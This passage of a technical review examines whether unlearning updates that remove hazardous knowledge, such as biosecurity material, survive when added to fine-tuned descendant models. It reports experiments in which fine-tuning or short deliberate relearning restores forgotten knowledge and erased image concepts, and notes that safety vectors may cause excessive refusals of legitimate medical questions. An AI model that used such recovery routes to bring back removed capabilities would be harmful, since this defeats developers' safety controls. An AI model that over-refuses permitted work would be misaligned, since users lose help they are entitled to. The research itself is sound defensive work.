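It is unclear which models received the updates. The paper's formula starts with a model fine-tuned from the base, as in the developer's case. But according to the account of the experiment, McKinney and colleagues fine-tuned the three unlearned models, with the original Zephyr as a control, and the chart's caption also refers to fine-tuning the unlearned model. If they then added each update to the model that already contained it, the weights they tested were θ0 + 2u + a′, whereas the developer's would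 be θ0 + a + u.

In the four-weight example, suppose fine-tuning starts from the unlearned base, (−0.6, −0.3, 0.5, 0), and continues until the skill loss reaches its minimum. The first, second and fourth weights move to the values that minimize this loss, but the third stays at 0.5 because it has no effect on the skill.

| Procedure | Weights | Skill loss above its minimum | Memory score |
|---|---|---|---|
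| Unlearn, then fine-tune | (0.8, −0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | 0 | 0.3 |
| Unlearn, fine-tune, add u again | (0.2, −0.7, 1.0, 0.1) | 0.405 | −0.8 |
| Fine-tune the base, add u once | (0.2, −0.7, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.405 | −0.3 |

Adding u a second time makes the forgetting look stronger than it would be for the developer, because the third weight has now moved by 0.5 twice. If fine-tuning had reversed all of u, adding it again would not exaggerate the forgetting, because the total would equal a single addition. The scores cannot show whether fine-tuning reversed all of u in Zephyr, because a model can recover its answers without its weights returning to their old values.

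A clean test would use the control model, fine-tuning the original Zephyr on each data set and adding each update once to give exactly θ0 + a + u. Until someone reports the scores from this test separately, the experiment supports the claim that an old update still has some effect after further training, but does not establish the size of that effect in an ordinary descendant.

### Why fine-tuning reverses an earlier update

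The first row of the table also explains why so many unlearned models recover what they forgot. If the skill loss is quadratic and training runs to its minimum, the change from fine-tuning an unlearned model is

a′ = a − u_S

where u_S is the part of u that lies in directions the skill is sensitive to. Fine-tuning makes the change it would have made anyway and also reverses whatever part of u harms the skill. In the example, it restores the memory score from −1.1 to 0.3 without using any of the forgotten data.

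This would explain K-FADE's uneven resistance. Its biology steps used Wikitext as the retain set, so the update should barely affect predictions on Wikitext, and training on Wikitext has little to repair. That retain set included no biology papers. If the update harmed predictions on ordinary biology, training on such papers would reduce that harm and could bring back hazardous knowledge with it. RMU also used Wikitext as its retain set but did not resist, so the retain set cannot be the whole explanation.

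An existing descendant was fine-tuned before the forgetting update u was applied, so its own weight change includes no repair of the forgetting. Evidence from fine-tuning after unlearning therefore cannot show how much of u that change will cancel. It does show that if the owner keeps training the descendant after u is added, the new training can remove the forgetting, just as it does in an unlearned base model.

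### Six harmless fine-tuning tasks

*Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, measures this loss on six tasks unrelated to weapons: school mathematics, news topics, film-review sentiment, pronoun puzzles, logical entailment and paraphrase detection. The researchers unlearned WMDP material from Zephyr-7B and then fine-tuned the model separately on each task until its accuracy stopped improving.

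They also tested a remedy, invariant LLM unlearning (ILU), which adds a penalty to the unlearning loss. To compute it, they multiply the model's output by a number w and square the slope of an unrelated task's loss with respect to w at w = 1. The penalty is zero when slightly rescaling the output would not improve the task, a sign, requiring little compute, that fine-tuning has little to correct. The main version computes the penalty only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

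Forget quality here is one minus accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, so higher is better. The original model scored 0.36 before fine-tuning and averaged 0.37 after it. The harmless-task column averages scores taken at three points in training across the six tasks. The last column shows scores after one training pass over just 60 examples from the forget set.

| Unlearning method | Before fine-tuning | After harmless tasks | After forget-set text |
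|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| RMU with ILU | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| NPO with ILU | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

RMU raised forget quality by 0.32 on the base, but after the harmless tasks its models were only 0.05 better than fine-tuned models that had never been unlearned, a loss of about 84% of the effect. NPO began with a weaker effect and lost about 38% of it. The harmless tasks reversed the unlearning rather than teaching the models hazardous biology, since the original model's scores show that the offset was almost zero.

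ILU also helped on tasks other than mathematics. After RMU with ILU, forget quality was between 0.62 and 0.67 on every task, including the five that the penalty had not used. Average accuracy on the new tasks hardly changed, at 82.32% with ILU and 82.43% without it. A developer could also compute u with ILU and add it to existing descendants. But Wang and colleagues tested only fine-tuning done after the forgetting update, and resistance to future training does not guarantee that an update will work in weights that have already changed.

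How much of the forgetting is lost depends heavily on the fine-tuning task. On the news part of MUSE, NPO lowered the verbatim-recall score from 58.40 to 2.53. Fine-tuning on the pronoun puzzles raised it to 57.27, almost the original level, while fine-tuning on film reviews raised it only to 3.63. The other four tasks gave scores between 13.96 and 35.38. None of these tasks involves reciting news articles, so a developer could not have predicted the spread from their subject matter. With ILU, the score never exceeded 2.07. However, the ILU model reached only 59.00% on the pronoun puzzles, compared with 67.40% for the NPO model, so the articles may have stayed forgotten partly because the ILU model learned less.

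Factual knowledge recovered more than verbatim recall. On the Harry Potter part of MUSE, both scores were zero after NPO. Fine-tuning raised verbatim recall to at most 9.69, compared with 99.80 originally, but raised factual recall to between 31.58 and 38.03, more than half of the original 59.40. A developer who checks only for copied passages could miss most of this recovery.

### Do the two changes point in opposite directions?

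Wang and colleagues also measured the cosine between the fine-tuning change a and the forgetting update u. It was −0.92 for NPO and −0.64 for NPO with ILU. Taken at face value, the NPO figure would mean that 85% of the squared length of u lies in the direction opposite to a, so adding the update to the descendant would largely undo its fine-tuning.

The analysis does not name the data used to compute a. Elsewhere the paper defines an unrelated task as one whose task vector has a cosine near zero with the forget set's, and gives GSM8K and WMDP as an example. If a came from GSM8K, a cosine of −0.92 is hard to reconcile with that example. Both could be true only if the NPO update pointed almost directly opposite to mathematics training but was only weakly related to the direction in which a model learns the WMDP texts. If a came from the WMDP texts, the strongly negative cosine would be unsurprising,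 because unlearning would roughly reverse the learning.

A cosine of magnitude 0.92 is also unlikely for an unrelated skill, since even McClendon's two checkpoints from a single training run had a cosine of only about 0.8. The developer should compute the cosine for the actual descendant rather than assume that its fine-tuning opposes the update this strongly.

The paper's reason for expecting a negative cosine, that fine-tuning on unrelated data cannot by itself make a model forget, is insufficient. A change at right angles to u would not make the model forget either, and its cosine is zero.

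The researchers then fine-tuned the unlearned models and compared the resulting change a′ with u. The cosine was −0.41 for NPO and 0.09 for ILU, which fits the better survival of forgetting under ILU. The fraction of u that a′ removes is

−cosine × ‖a′‖ / ‖u‖

so a cosine of −0.41 means that fine-tuning reverses 41% of u if the two changes are equally long, and much less if a′ is short. The paper does not give the lengths. It also proposes a second warning sign, a positive cosine between a′ and the ordinary fine-tuning change a. By that measure ILU looks worse than NPO, at 0.36 against 0.16, although it preserved more of the forgetting. Of the two signs, only the comparison with u agrees with the test scores.

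### Unrelated, related and forget-set data

In both Zephyr studies, training on data closer to the forget set seemed to undo more of the forgetting. Training on sixty forget-set examples removed all of RMU's effect, while full training on the harmless tasks left a little of it. For K-FADE, training on biology papers undid more of the forgetting than training on Wikitext.

Relatedness matters less if u avoids the directions that other data use. *RepSelect* (2026) builds an update for each weight matrix from activations and gradients, after removing the directions in which they vary most. What remains responds mainly to features specific to the forget set. The test reports the probability that Llama-3.1-8B gives to the answers on WMDP biology questions, with the highest value over ten passes of fine-tuning:

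| Model | Before fine-tuning | Wikitext | Biology web text | Relearning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.0% | 16.3% | 16.6% | 16.8% |
| NPO | 13.7% | 13.7% | 14.2% | 14.8% |
| RepSelect | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 3.8% |

The order is the same as in the Zephyr studies, but the differences for RepSelect are small. NPO also looks stable here, but only because the model had hardly forgotten anything that fine-tuning could restore. The comparison limited how far each method could change the model's predictions on Wikitext, and within that limit NPO lowered the answer probability by only 2.3 points.

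Fine-tuning data related to the forgotten material also affects how much an existing descendant's changes cancel the forgetting. Most of these experiments fine-tuned models that had already been unlearned, so they do not show whether the models learned the material from the new data or the fine-tuning weakened the forgetting update.

### Unlearning across related image classifiers

A developer can also share information about which weights matter, so that each descendant gets its own update. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Fishers Harvest Parallel Unlearning in Inherited Model Networks*, tried this on families of image classifiers in which models inherit from earlier ones. They took the first model that learned the unwanted classes and measured how sensitive its predictions on those classes were to each weight in the last layer. They then shared these sensitivities with every model in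 the family. For each model, they compared the shared sensitivities with ones computed on that model's own training data, and shrank the weights that mattered much more to the unwanted classes than to everything else.

The method adapts to a descendant's changes because the size of each correction depends on the descendant's own weights and data. It therefore avoids the sign conflicts that can arise when the same u is added to models with different a. However, every owner must compute sensitivities on the training data, whereas adding u requires no training data.

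Accuracy on the unwanted classes fell to zero in most tests, but some models still recognized them, including three AlexNet classifiers that kept 20.28% accuracy after an attempt to remove ten classes. Accuracy on the retained classes sometimes fell sharply. In one family of DenseNet161 models, the method removed ten classes from all three models tested, but accuracy on the remaining classes was 85.95%, 54.61% and 45.46%, compared with 99.99% for each after retraining. With ResNet18, a smaller network, models at the same three positions in the family kept 99.33%, 97.51% and 98.45%.

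Descendants sometimes did better than the model they came from. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two ResNet18 models from a common original and removed ten classes, the original kept 75.36% accuracy on the other classes and its descendants kept about 98% and 99%.

Removing a class in this way is probably much easier than removing knowledge from a language model. A classifier's last layer has a separate output for each class, and weakening that output is enough to bring accuracy on the class to zero, even if earlier layers still detect the object. A language model uses the same outputs for all its knowledge, so a developer can't remove virology by weakening one of them.

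### Erased concepts that return in image generators

Owners fine-tune image generators at least as freely as language models, and developers often want to erase celebrities, characters or styles from them. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased concepts from Stable Diffusion with seven methods, then fine-tuned the models on other concepts of the same general kind. For example, after erasing 100 celebrities, they trained on pictures of different celebrities. The table shows, for four of the methods, how often an automatic classifier recognized the erased concept in the generated images.

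| Method | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Objects, before | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

ESD and EraseDiff train the model to ignore the unwanted concept, and fine-tuning reversed nearly all of that training in the object test. UCE calculates a direct edit to the weights that connect words to images, replacing a particular celebrity with a general idea such as "a person", and fine-tuning barely changed its erasure. MACE combines a direct edit with further training, and its celebrity results fell between those of the other methods. The strength of the initial erasure did not predict how well it lasted, since EraseDiff started at zero in the celebrity test and still lost most of its effect.

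Erased concepts also reappeared in response to prompts that didn't request them. After fine-tuning, some models that had been made to forget automobiles drew one when the prompt requested an airplane. Testing only prompts that name the erased concept would miss this.

Suriyakumar and colleagues explain the return with a linear model of an image generator, which learns to predict the noise added to a training picture. They attribute it to overlap between the erased directions and those that fine-tuning changes, and they show that low curvature can turn a small gradient into a large change in the weights. A direct calculation in their model shows that erasure itself creates a gradient. If erasing has set the weights to zero in some directions, the gradient in those directions is

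−2√n · P

where n is the share of noise in the training picture and P is the projection onto the erased directions. Noise covers every direction, so this gradient appears whichever pictures the owner uses, and training starts to rebuild what the developer removed.

The same calculation gives a more encouraging result when the forgetting update is transferred to a model that has already been fine-tuned. Before erasure, the base already predicts the noise well in the directions to be erased, so fine-tuning it on pictures that vary there in the usual way leaves the weights nearly unchanged. Adding the forgetting update afterwards removes the base's contribution in those directions and leaves only the small part that fine-tuning added. Real generators are not linear, but the example shows how an update that later training easily reverses can still work well in an existing descendant.

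Deliberate attempts at recovery are a harder test than ordinary fine-tuning. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports that short fine-tuning runs designed to reactivate erased concepts brought them back with high visual quality after both ESD and UCE. The original images may therefore still be recoverable after UCE, even though its erasure withstood fine-tuning on other celebrities.

### Erasing updates moved to community models

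Lyu and colleagues moved an erasing update between image generators without retraining it. In *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (2023), they trained small adapters on Stable Diffusion 1.4, one for each unwanted concept. An adapter changes a layer's output from Wx to

Wx + γ(v·x)s

where x is the input, W the layer's weights, v and s are learned vectors, and γ sets the strength. With γ fixed, this is the same as adding a forgetting update to the weights, one that responds to a single input direction, v, and always pushes the output along s.

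They then added the adapters unchanged to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and to three popular community models, Chilloutmix, Realistic Vision and Dreamshaper-8. In the sample images, the unwanted concepts are gone and other subjects are largely intact. This is almost exactly the developer's procedure, and it worked on models that other people had fine-tuned. But the main evidence for the transfer is a selection of images, which cannot show how often the erasure fails or how much weaker it is than in the original model.

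Unlike a plain weight update, the adapters have a strength γ that rises with how closely the prompt's words match the erased concept. This protects unrelated images, but a prompt that describes Van Gogh's style without naming him may activate the adapter only weakly. An owner can remove an adapter that is kept separate, but merging it permanently into the weights makes its strength independent of the prompt.

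Developers can also replace a component that the descendants share. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that a developer can erase concepts from CLIP's text encoder, which turns prompts into numbers, and use the edited encoder in other generators that use CLIP. If an owner fine-tuned only the image-producing part, a is zero throughout the encoder, so the two changes share no weights. The forgetting can fail only if the fine-tuned part has learned to produce the unwanted image from the encoder's altered output.

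## Whether the transferred forgetting damages the descendant's skills

After adding forgetting updates to their fine-tuned copies of Zephyr-7B, McKinney and colleagues tested the copies only on hazardous biology, so their results do not show whether the copies kept anything they had learned from fine-tuning. They could easily have checked whether a copy trained on harmless biology papers predicted such papers as well after the update as before it.

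Without that check, a developer has to estimate the risk to a descendant's skill from other experiments on how forgetting updates affect the base model, how they affect knowledge close to the forgotten material, and how adding safety updates affects the skills of fine-tuned models.

### Side effects on the base model

An update that harms the base model in some subject will probably harm descendants that specialize in that subject. To look for such harm, McKinney and colleagues had the original Zephyr answer 30,000 everyday instructions from the Alpaca data set. They then measured how much each unlearned model's predictions differed from the original's on those answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability. All three updates covered computer security as well as hazardous biology.

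| Model | Divergence on instructions (×10⁻²) | MMLU accuracy (%) | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 58.4 | 7.2 |
| K-FADE | 2.9 | 57.2 | 6.91 |
| RMU | 5.3 | 57.5 | 6.71 |
| ELM | 6.7 | 56.7 | 6.86 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades written answers out of ten. K-FADE changed the model's answers only about half as much as RMU did, but the two have nearly the same MMLU accuracy (the standard error is 0.4 points), so a developer who looked only at MMLU would see no difference between them.

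The methods also affected answers in very different patterns that the averages don't show. ELM changed nearly all answers somewhat, but few radically. RMU left most answers almost unchanged and severely damaged a small number. K-FADE severely damaged a similar share but changed the rest less than RMU did. When asked how a virus enters a host cell, the K-FADE model produced meaningless fragments, with a divergence of 17.76. If that figure is on the same scale as the average, about fifty such answers among the 30,000 would account for K-FADE's entire average of 0.029.

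The risk to a descendant therefore depends on which answers the update ruins. K-FADE's worst failures were on cell biology, virology and genetics, including a request to compare two DNA sequences, so its update could harm a model for molecular biology. RMU's worst failures were summaries of short texts about smallpox, Ebola and the coronavirus, so its update could harm a model that summarizes notes on infectious disease. Both methods also caused large changes on text about hacking, which puts models for security work at risk.

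ELM's worst failures were in programming, so coding models are the descendants most obviously at risk. When asked to find the entry point of a five-line C program, the ELM model replied with a "fun fact" about an astronomer. ELM also slightly affected almost every answer, which could hurt a descendant that must produce exact wording or layout.

The evidence for these predictions about descendants is uneven. McKinney and colleagues picked out the answers with the largest divergence, which shows where each model fails but not how often. They did not run a programming benchmark on the ELM model. A coding descendant may also rely on features the base hardly used, so it could lose more or less skill than the base did.

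A second experiment in the same paper gives more reason for concern about knowledge acquired in fine-tuning. The researchers used one K-FADE step to remove 10% of TOFU's 200 invented authors from a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights that had been fine-tuned on all of them. The table compares the result with a model fine-tuned only on the other 90%. The scores measure how much each model's answers overlap with the reference answers.

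| Questions about | Trained without the forgotten authors | After K-FADE |
|---|---|---|
| Retained invented authors | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| Real authors | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| World facts | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The model kept almost all of its general knowledge from pretraining, but its score on the invented authors it was supposed to remember fell by nearly half, even though K-FADE had computed its curvature on those authors to protect that knowledge. The model had learned about them recently, which may explain the loss, but their similarity to the forgotten authors may explain it equally well. The measure also penalizes correct answers given in different words. But a transferred update would not have even the protection K-FADE gave these authors, because the developer computes the update without the descendant's training data.

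### Skills close to the forgotten material

The theorem by Li and colleagues on subtracting one task from a model trained on another also gives a rough price for α, the similarity of the two tasks. Fine-tuning on the first task gives its correct answers a margin of about 1, meaning that the output exceeds the decision threshold by that amount. Adding the second task's vector at strength λ changes this margin to about

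1 + λα

With λ at −1 and α at 0.5, subtraction therefore halves the margin on the first task (the skill) and lowers the margin on the second by about 1. Each unit of forgetting removes roughly α units of skill, and the loss on the first task grows at least in proportion to |λ|α until the model is useless at it.

Li and colleagues tested the idea on Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on the first two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice*, which gave them something like a descendant. They also fine-tuned the original Phi-1.5 on the first Harry Potter book alone and subtracted that weight change from the three-book model. This comes closer to the missing measurement than the Zephyr experiment does, because they reported both what the fine-tuned model forgot and what it kept.

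The table shows how far each book's Rouge-L score fell at full strength. Rouge-L is based on the longest sequence of words that the model's text shares, in order, with the book.

| Model and type of update | First Harry Potter (to forget) | Second Harry Potter | *Pride and Prejudice* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5, full fine-tuning | 37% | 35% | 15% |
| Phi-1.5, adapter | 36% | 24% | 14% |
| Phi-3-small, adapter | 56% | 42% or 52% | 21% |

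(For the second Harry Potter book on Phi-3-small, a model with 7 billion weights, the paper states a fall of 52%, but its scores imply 42%.)

The researchers estimated similarity by comparing the outputs of models fine-tuned on each book, and got 0.50 for the two Harry Potter books and 0.24 for the first of them and *Pride and Prejudice*. Performance fell more on the book closer to the forgotten one in every row, as the theorem predicts. But the damage was larger than the similarities suggest. With full fine-tuning, performance on the second Harry Potter book fell 93% as much as on the first, and performance on *Pride and Prejudice* fell 41% as much.

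Some of this is probably general damage. Subtracting a long vector can make a model write worse about everything, and the experiment didn't include a random vector for comparison. Rouge-L is also a crude measure, because any two English passages share some words, so the score can't fall to zero. On Phi-1.5, the adapter removed about as much of the first book as full fine-tuning did, but did about a third less damage to the second. The damage therefore depends on more than subject matter, and the developer can reduce it by computing the update differently.

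The experiment differs from a real transfer in two ways. The model learned the unwanted book in the same fine-tuning run as the books to be kept, whereas a developer usually wants to remove something the base model learned in pretraining. Reproducing a novel also differs from skills such as diagnosing a disease or writing a program, which may draw on many sources and survive the loss of one.

Similar subjects could be hard to separate because their texts overlap or because the model processes them with the same internal features. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested the second explanation by keeping the data fixed and varying the model. They trained six small language models on English Wikipedia, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer for biology. In some training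 steps, biology articles could change only these reserved weights, and the model processed a sample of other articles without them. The share of such steps ranged from 0% to 100% across the six models.

Models that received more of this training had internal representations of biology that were further from those of other subjects. Wybitul and colleagues made every model forget biology with three methods and compared the damage to other subjects at the same amount of forgetting. With RMU and a weighted form of gradient ascent, the models that separated biology best suffered about a quarter as much damage as the model with ordinary training. The third method trains on retained text while pushing the weights away from their original values. With it, the damage was smaller by a factor of only about 1.3, and the error ranges overlapped.

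They also examined medicine, chemistry and earth science, which the unlearning methods did nothing to protect. The damage was greater in these neighbouring subjects than in distant ones. Under gradient ascent, ordinary training again made the damage about four times as large. RMU showed no clear order, perhaps because its average damage was too small to compare.

The study supports the idea that shared features are one cause of collateral damage, although the special training may also have changed other properties of the models. Its models had only 254 million weights, and none was a descendant. The ordinary model was the most entangled of the six, which is discouraging for a transfer because a developer's existing base model and the descendants built on it have also had ordinary training. The developer could try separating a hazardous subject from its neighbours in the next base model, but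 not in the existing one.

The third method would also be a poor source of updates to transfer. It deliberately makes the weight change long and relies on training with retained text to repair the harm. A descendant would receive the long change along with repairs made for the base model, and the damage to its skill grows with the square of the change's length.

### A biology model that must forget biosecurity hazards

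All these difficulties arise when the developer removes knowledge useful for biological weapons and then transfers the update to a model that a company has fine-tuned for infectious disease research. The forgotten knowledge and the research skill share facts, vocabulary and probably internal features. Fine-tuning on virology may also have strengthened the same features that the update weakens.

Some loss of skill may be unavoidable. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, finds that this depends on where the unwanted knowledge came from. If it came from fine-tuning, the original model already meets the requirement for forgetting and has lost nothing when measured against itself. If it came from pretraining, the paper proves, under certain assumptions, that every nearby model that forgets enough must also lose some of what it should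 retain. In its experiments, pretrained knowledge also faded more slowly, averaged over eight unlearning methods. Tests on invented authors, whose details are learned in fine-tuning, may therefore understate the loss of skill from removing hazardous biosecurity knowledge, which comes from pretraining.

The developer can divide the research model's questions into groups before deciding how much loss to accept. Questions about hospital statistics or drug prices are unrelated to the hazard, so a fall in accuracy on them is damage. Questions about making a pathogen more dangerous are the ones the forgetting update is meant to affect. Questions about ordinary virology, such as how viruses enter cells or why some vaccines need boosters, fall in between. A person can sometimes work out a hazardous answer from such facts, so a developer who wants accuracy on the hazardous questions near chance may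 have to let the model forget some of them. No rule for combining weights can decide how many, because that depends on which risks and uses the developer considers more important.

A model that had never read the hazardous papers would answer a question about viral entry with an ordinary sentence, perhaps a vague or mistaken one, rather than the fragments that K-FADE produced. McKinney and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes text on the forgotten subject much less fluent and falls short of retraining in this respect. When the research model answers a basic virology question with gibberish, the developer can therefore count that as damage without knowing how much accuracy the model had to lose in order to forget.

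To estimate the necessary loss of accuracy, the developer could directly unlearn one biology descendant, with the owner's training data in the retain set, until it has forgotten as much as the transferred model. The developer would then compare the two on ordinary virology. Suppose the original descendant scores 80%, the directly unlearned one 74% and the transferred one 65%. The transfer then lowers the score by nine points more than direct unlearning does. Some of the six points lost under direct unlearning may also be avoidable, since that method is imperfect. The comparison requires a training run and the owner's cooperation, but only for one representative model.

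### Safety updates added to fine-tuned models

Researchers have measured skills more carefully after adding a different kind of update. Fine-tuning often makes a chat model more willing to answer harmful requests, even if the new data are harmless. In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) propose RESTA, which repairs this by adding a safety vector to the fine-tuned weights. To get the vector, they trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B to comply with 100 harmful requests, then subtracted the unsafe model's weights from the original's. The arithmetic is the same as in a transfer, with the safety vector in place of u and a strength of 0.5.

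They tested five fine-tuned skills. These are the scores for the models they had fine-tuned with adapters:

| Skill | Llama 2 | Fine-tuned | With safety vector | With safety vector and DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 61.4 | 65.0 | 64.2 | 63.0 |
| Hindi | 35.6 | 41.5 | 40.6 | 40.7 |
| English | 87.0 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| Code | 11.6 | 15.9 | 14.6 | 15.2 |
| Mathematics | 22.7 | 26.4 | 26.4 | 25.5 |

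Bhardwaj and colleagues report an average loss of 2.41% relative to the fine-tuned scores. This understates the damage from an owner's point of view, because Llama 2 already had most of each score before fine-tuning. The safety vector removed about 20% of the improvement from fine-tuning on average, and 29% in code. For fully fine-tuned models, the same calculation gives an average loss of only about 1%, because mathematics improved slightly and Chinese and English did not change.

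The individual differences are small enough to be partly chance. On HumanEval's 164 coding problems, for example, the adapter model solved 26 before the safety vector was added and 24 after. No score in the table collapsed, as scores do in some merges of skills. The safety vector also reduced the share of harmful answers on the researchers' own test from 33.6% to 13.2% for the adapter models and from 22.2% to 4.7% for the fully fine-tuned ones, compared with 2.2% for the original Llama 2. The coding adapter model did badly on both coding and safety, solving fewer problems than before and still giving harmful answers to 20.9% of the questions.

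RESTA uses DARE in an unusual way, dropping 30% of the descendant's own change a and leaving the safety vector whole. In the adapter models, this lowered harmful answers by about another point on the same test. It also explains the weaker Chinese score in the last column, because dropping entries from a reduced that score from 65.0 to 62.2 before any safety vector was added. With full fine-tuning, the coding model solved three fewer problems after DARE and the safety vector were applied together, compared with one fewer after the safety vector alone.

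Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, extended the idea to 20 models fine-tuned from five base models on four tasks. They trained an adapter to restore safe behaviour in a deliberately weakened model, kept the layers that responded most to harmful requests, and added the result to each fine-tuned model. They then used a few examples to set one strength per layer for each descendant. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 28.4% on average, while task accuracy was 90.06% before and 90.12% after.

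That near-perfect average depends on one model, GLM-4-9B, which gained 5.92 points at sorting news articles by topic, for no obvious reason. The other 19 models lost an average of 0.25 points, which is still small, and 13 of the 20 got slightly worse. Wang and colleagues also tried one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, with every strength fixed at 1, which is closer to plain addition. This did little harm. Average accuracy was 90.44%, compared with 90.78% before the safety adapter and 90.99% with strengths adjusted for each descendant.

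The two studies are evidence against the most pessimistic view of transfers, that adding any foreign update to a fine-tuned model will ruin its skill. They provide much less evidence about forgetting. A safety update teaches a model to refuse certain requests, which the model can do by recognizing the request and changing its reply. The knowledge behind the refused answer can remain intact, and the model can still use it to answer harmless questions. A forgetting update is supposed to disable that knowledge, including the parts the model needs for harmless questions.

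RESTA's vector also restores a behaviour that the base already had. The owners fine-tuned a safe Llama 2, so the safety vector moves the descendant back towards weights that worked well together. A forgetting update instead moves it towards weights that neither its owner nor the developer has tried with the skill. The tested skills also have little to do with the harmful requests. Sorting news articles should rarely set off a refusal, but a medical model that must discuss lethal doses might start refusing legitimate questions. Wang and colleagues advise checking for excessive refusals.

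### Which test detects which damage

A lower score after a transfer can mean that the model has become worse at everything, that it has lost part of its skill, or that it still knows the answers but gives them in the wrong format. If the damage is general, the developer needs a weaker or better-targeted update. Losing part of a skill may be unavoidable if the model is to forget. A little more training can often fix the format, but the developer must repeat the forget test afterward.

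| Damage | What the user sees | Test that detects it |
|---|---|---|
| General | Worse writing and reasoning on ordinary requests | Divergence on everyday instructions, graded writing |
| Skill | Clear, well-formed answers that are wrong more often | Probability of the correct answer on the descendant's own task |
| Output format | Right answers in a form that software cannot read | Share of readable answers, marking by hand |

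The divergence test for a descendant should compare its answers before and after it receives the forgetting update. Comparing the updated descendant with the base model would mix the update's side effects with the intended changes from fine-tuning.

Common benchmarks don't distinguish between these kinds of damage. Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU often compare only the probabilities of the answer letters, so a model can write gibberish about viruses and lose barely a point. The tasks in SafeGene have fixed labels, so they could miss a decline in longer writing. HumanEval runs the model's program, which can fail because the method is wrong or because there is a stray sentence above the code. Either fault could explain the two problems that the RESTA coding model lost.

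The developer can separate lost formatting from lost skill by counting the answers in the required format. Suppose a medical model gave the right diagnostic code in 80% of cases, always in the required format, and the transferred model scores only 70%. If 87.5% of the transferred model's answers are in that format and 80% of those are correct, lost formatting explains the whole drop, since 0.875 × 0.80 = 0.70. If all its answers are in the required format, the drop reflects lost skill. This calculation assumes that formatting errors are no more common on hard cases, so the developer should also grade a sample of the misformatted answers by hand. Another check is to put two or three solved examples in the prompt, which can restore a lost format but will rarely supply missing medical knowledge.

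The developer can distinguish general damage from damage near the forgotten subject by sorting the test questions by how close they are to that subject. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) does this for ordinary unlearned models. It scores retained knowledge in tiers of similarity in meaning, separately checks questions that resemble the forgotten ones only in grammar or wording, and counts gibberish. For a medical descendant, the tiers might run from heart disease through bacterial infections to virology. General damage would lower scores in all the tiers by similar amounts. If only the virology score falls, the cause is more likely to be features that the medical skill shares with the forgotten material. A drop on unrelated questions that contain the word "virus", such as questions about computer viruses in a hospital's records system, would suggest that the update affects answers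 based on wording rather than subject.

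## Combining rules designed for forgetting and safety updates

When tests show that a forgetting update has damaged a descendant's skill, the developer can lower λ, but this weakens the forgetting everywhere. It would be better to shrink the update u only where the skill needs protection. TIES settles each conflict by the size of the two changes and DARE drops entries at random, so neither considers what a weight does. Newer rules look for agreement among several forgetting updates, measure how much each weight matters to each data set, or compare the directions in which two updates act. Most of their designers were working on unlearning in a single model, so the rules' effect on a separately trained change a can only be inferred from their formulas.

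### Agreement among forgetting updates

A task vector depends on the training settings as well as the data. Kim, Han and Choe (2025), in *NegMerge*, fine-tuned the image model CLIP on the same forget sets with different settings and subtracted the resulting weight changes. Accuracy on the unwanted images varied by up to 15 points. Their rule uses all the runs instead of picking the best one:

1. Fine-tune the model on the forget set 10 to 30 times with different settings, and record the weight changes f₁ to fₙ.
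2. Set an entry to zero unless all n changes have the same sign there.
3. Average the remaining entries and subtract the result.

The forgetting update is therefore

u = −m ⊙ (f₁ + … + fₙ)/n

where m is 1 at weights where every sign agrees and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Kim and colleagues reason that entries with a stable sign reflect the forget set, while the others reflect the training settings. Computing u requires only the forget set, but choosing its strength also requires a test of general ability. They required CLIP to keep at least 95% of its original ImageNet accuracy. These are the averages for CLIP ViT-B/32 over eight unwanted data sets:

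| Method | Accuracy on unwanted images (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.13 | 63.33 |
| Best single vector | 23.63 | 60.60 |
| Plain average | 22.50 | 60.55 |
| TIES | 26.21 | 61.08 |
| NegMerge | 20.76 | 60.36 |

NegMerge improves on a plain average by less than two points. Reversing its rule gives clearer support for the idea behind it. On photographs of cars, subtracting only the entries with conflicting signs left 40.2% accuracy, while subtracting only those with matching signs left 27.4%.

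With 30 runs, only 7% to 10% of the weights passed the filter in the three data sets for which Kim and colleagues give details. If the signs were random, they would match across all 30 runs for about two weights in a billion, so most of this agreement is not due to chance. Some of it may come from features that any fine-tuning on images would share, because every run started from the same model.

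Such a sparse update should suit a transfer, because it leaves at least 90% of the descendant's weights unchanged. Kim and colleagues also added their vectors to CLIP instead of subtracting them, which gives a rough idea of the side effects. With the NegMerge vector, the model recognized cars about as well as with the plain average (87.1% and 87.2%), but its ImageNet accuracy fell by only 5.0 points, compared with 11.4. However, the filter doesn't take a into account. If all the forgetting runs agree on a weight that the medical skill depends on, NegMerge would still change that weight in full. Kim and colleagues tested the rule only on the model they were unlearning.

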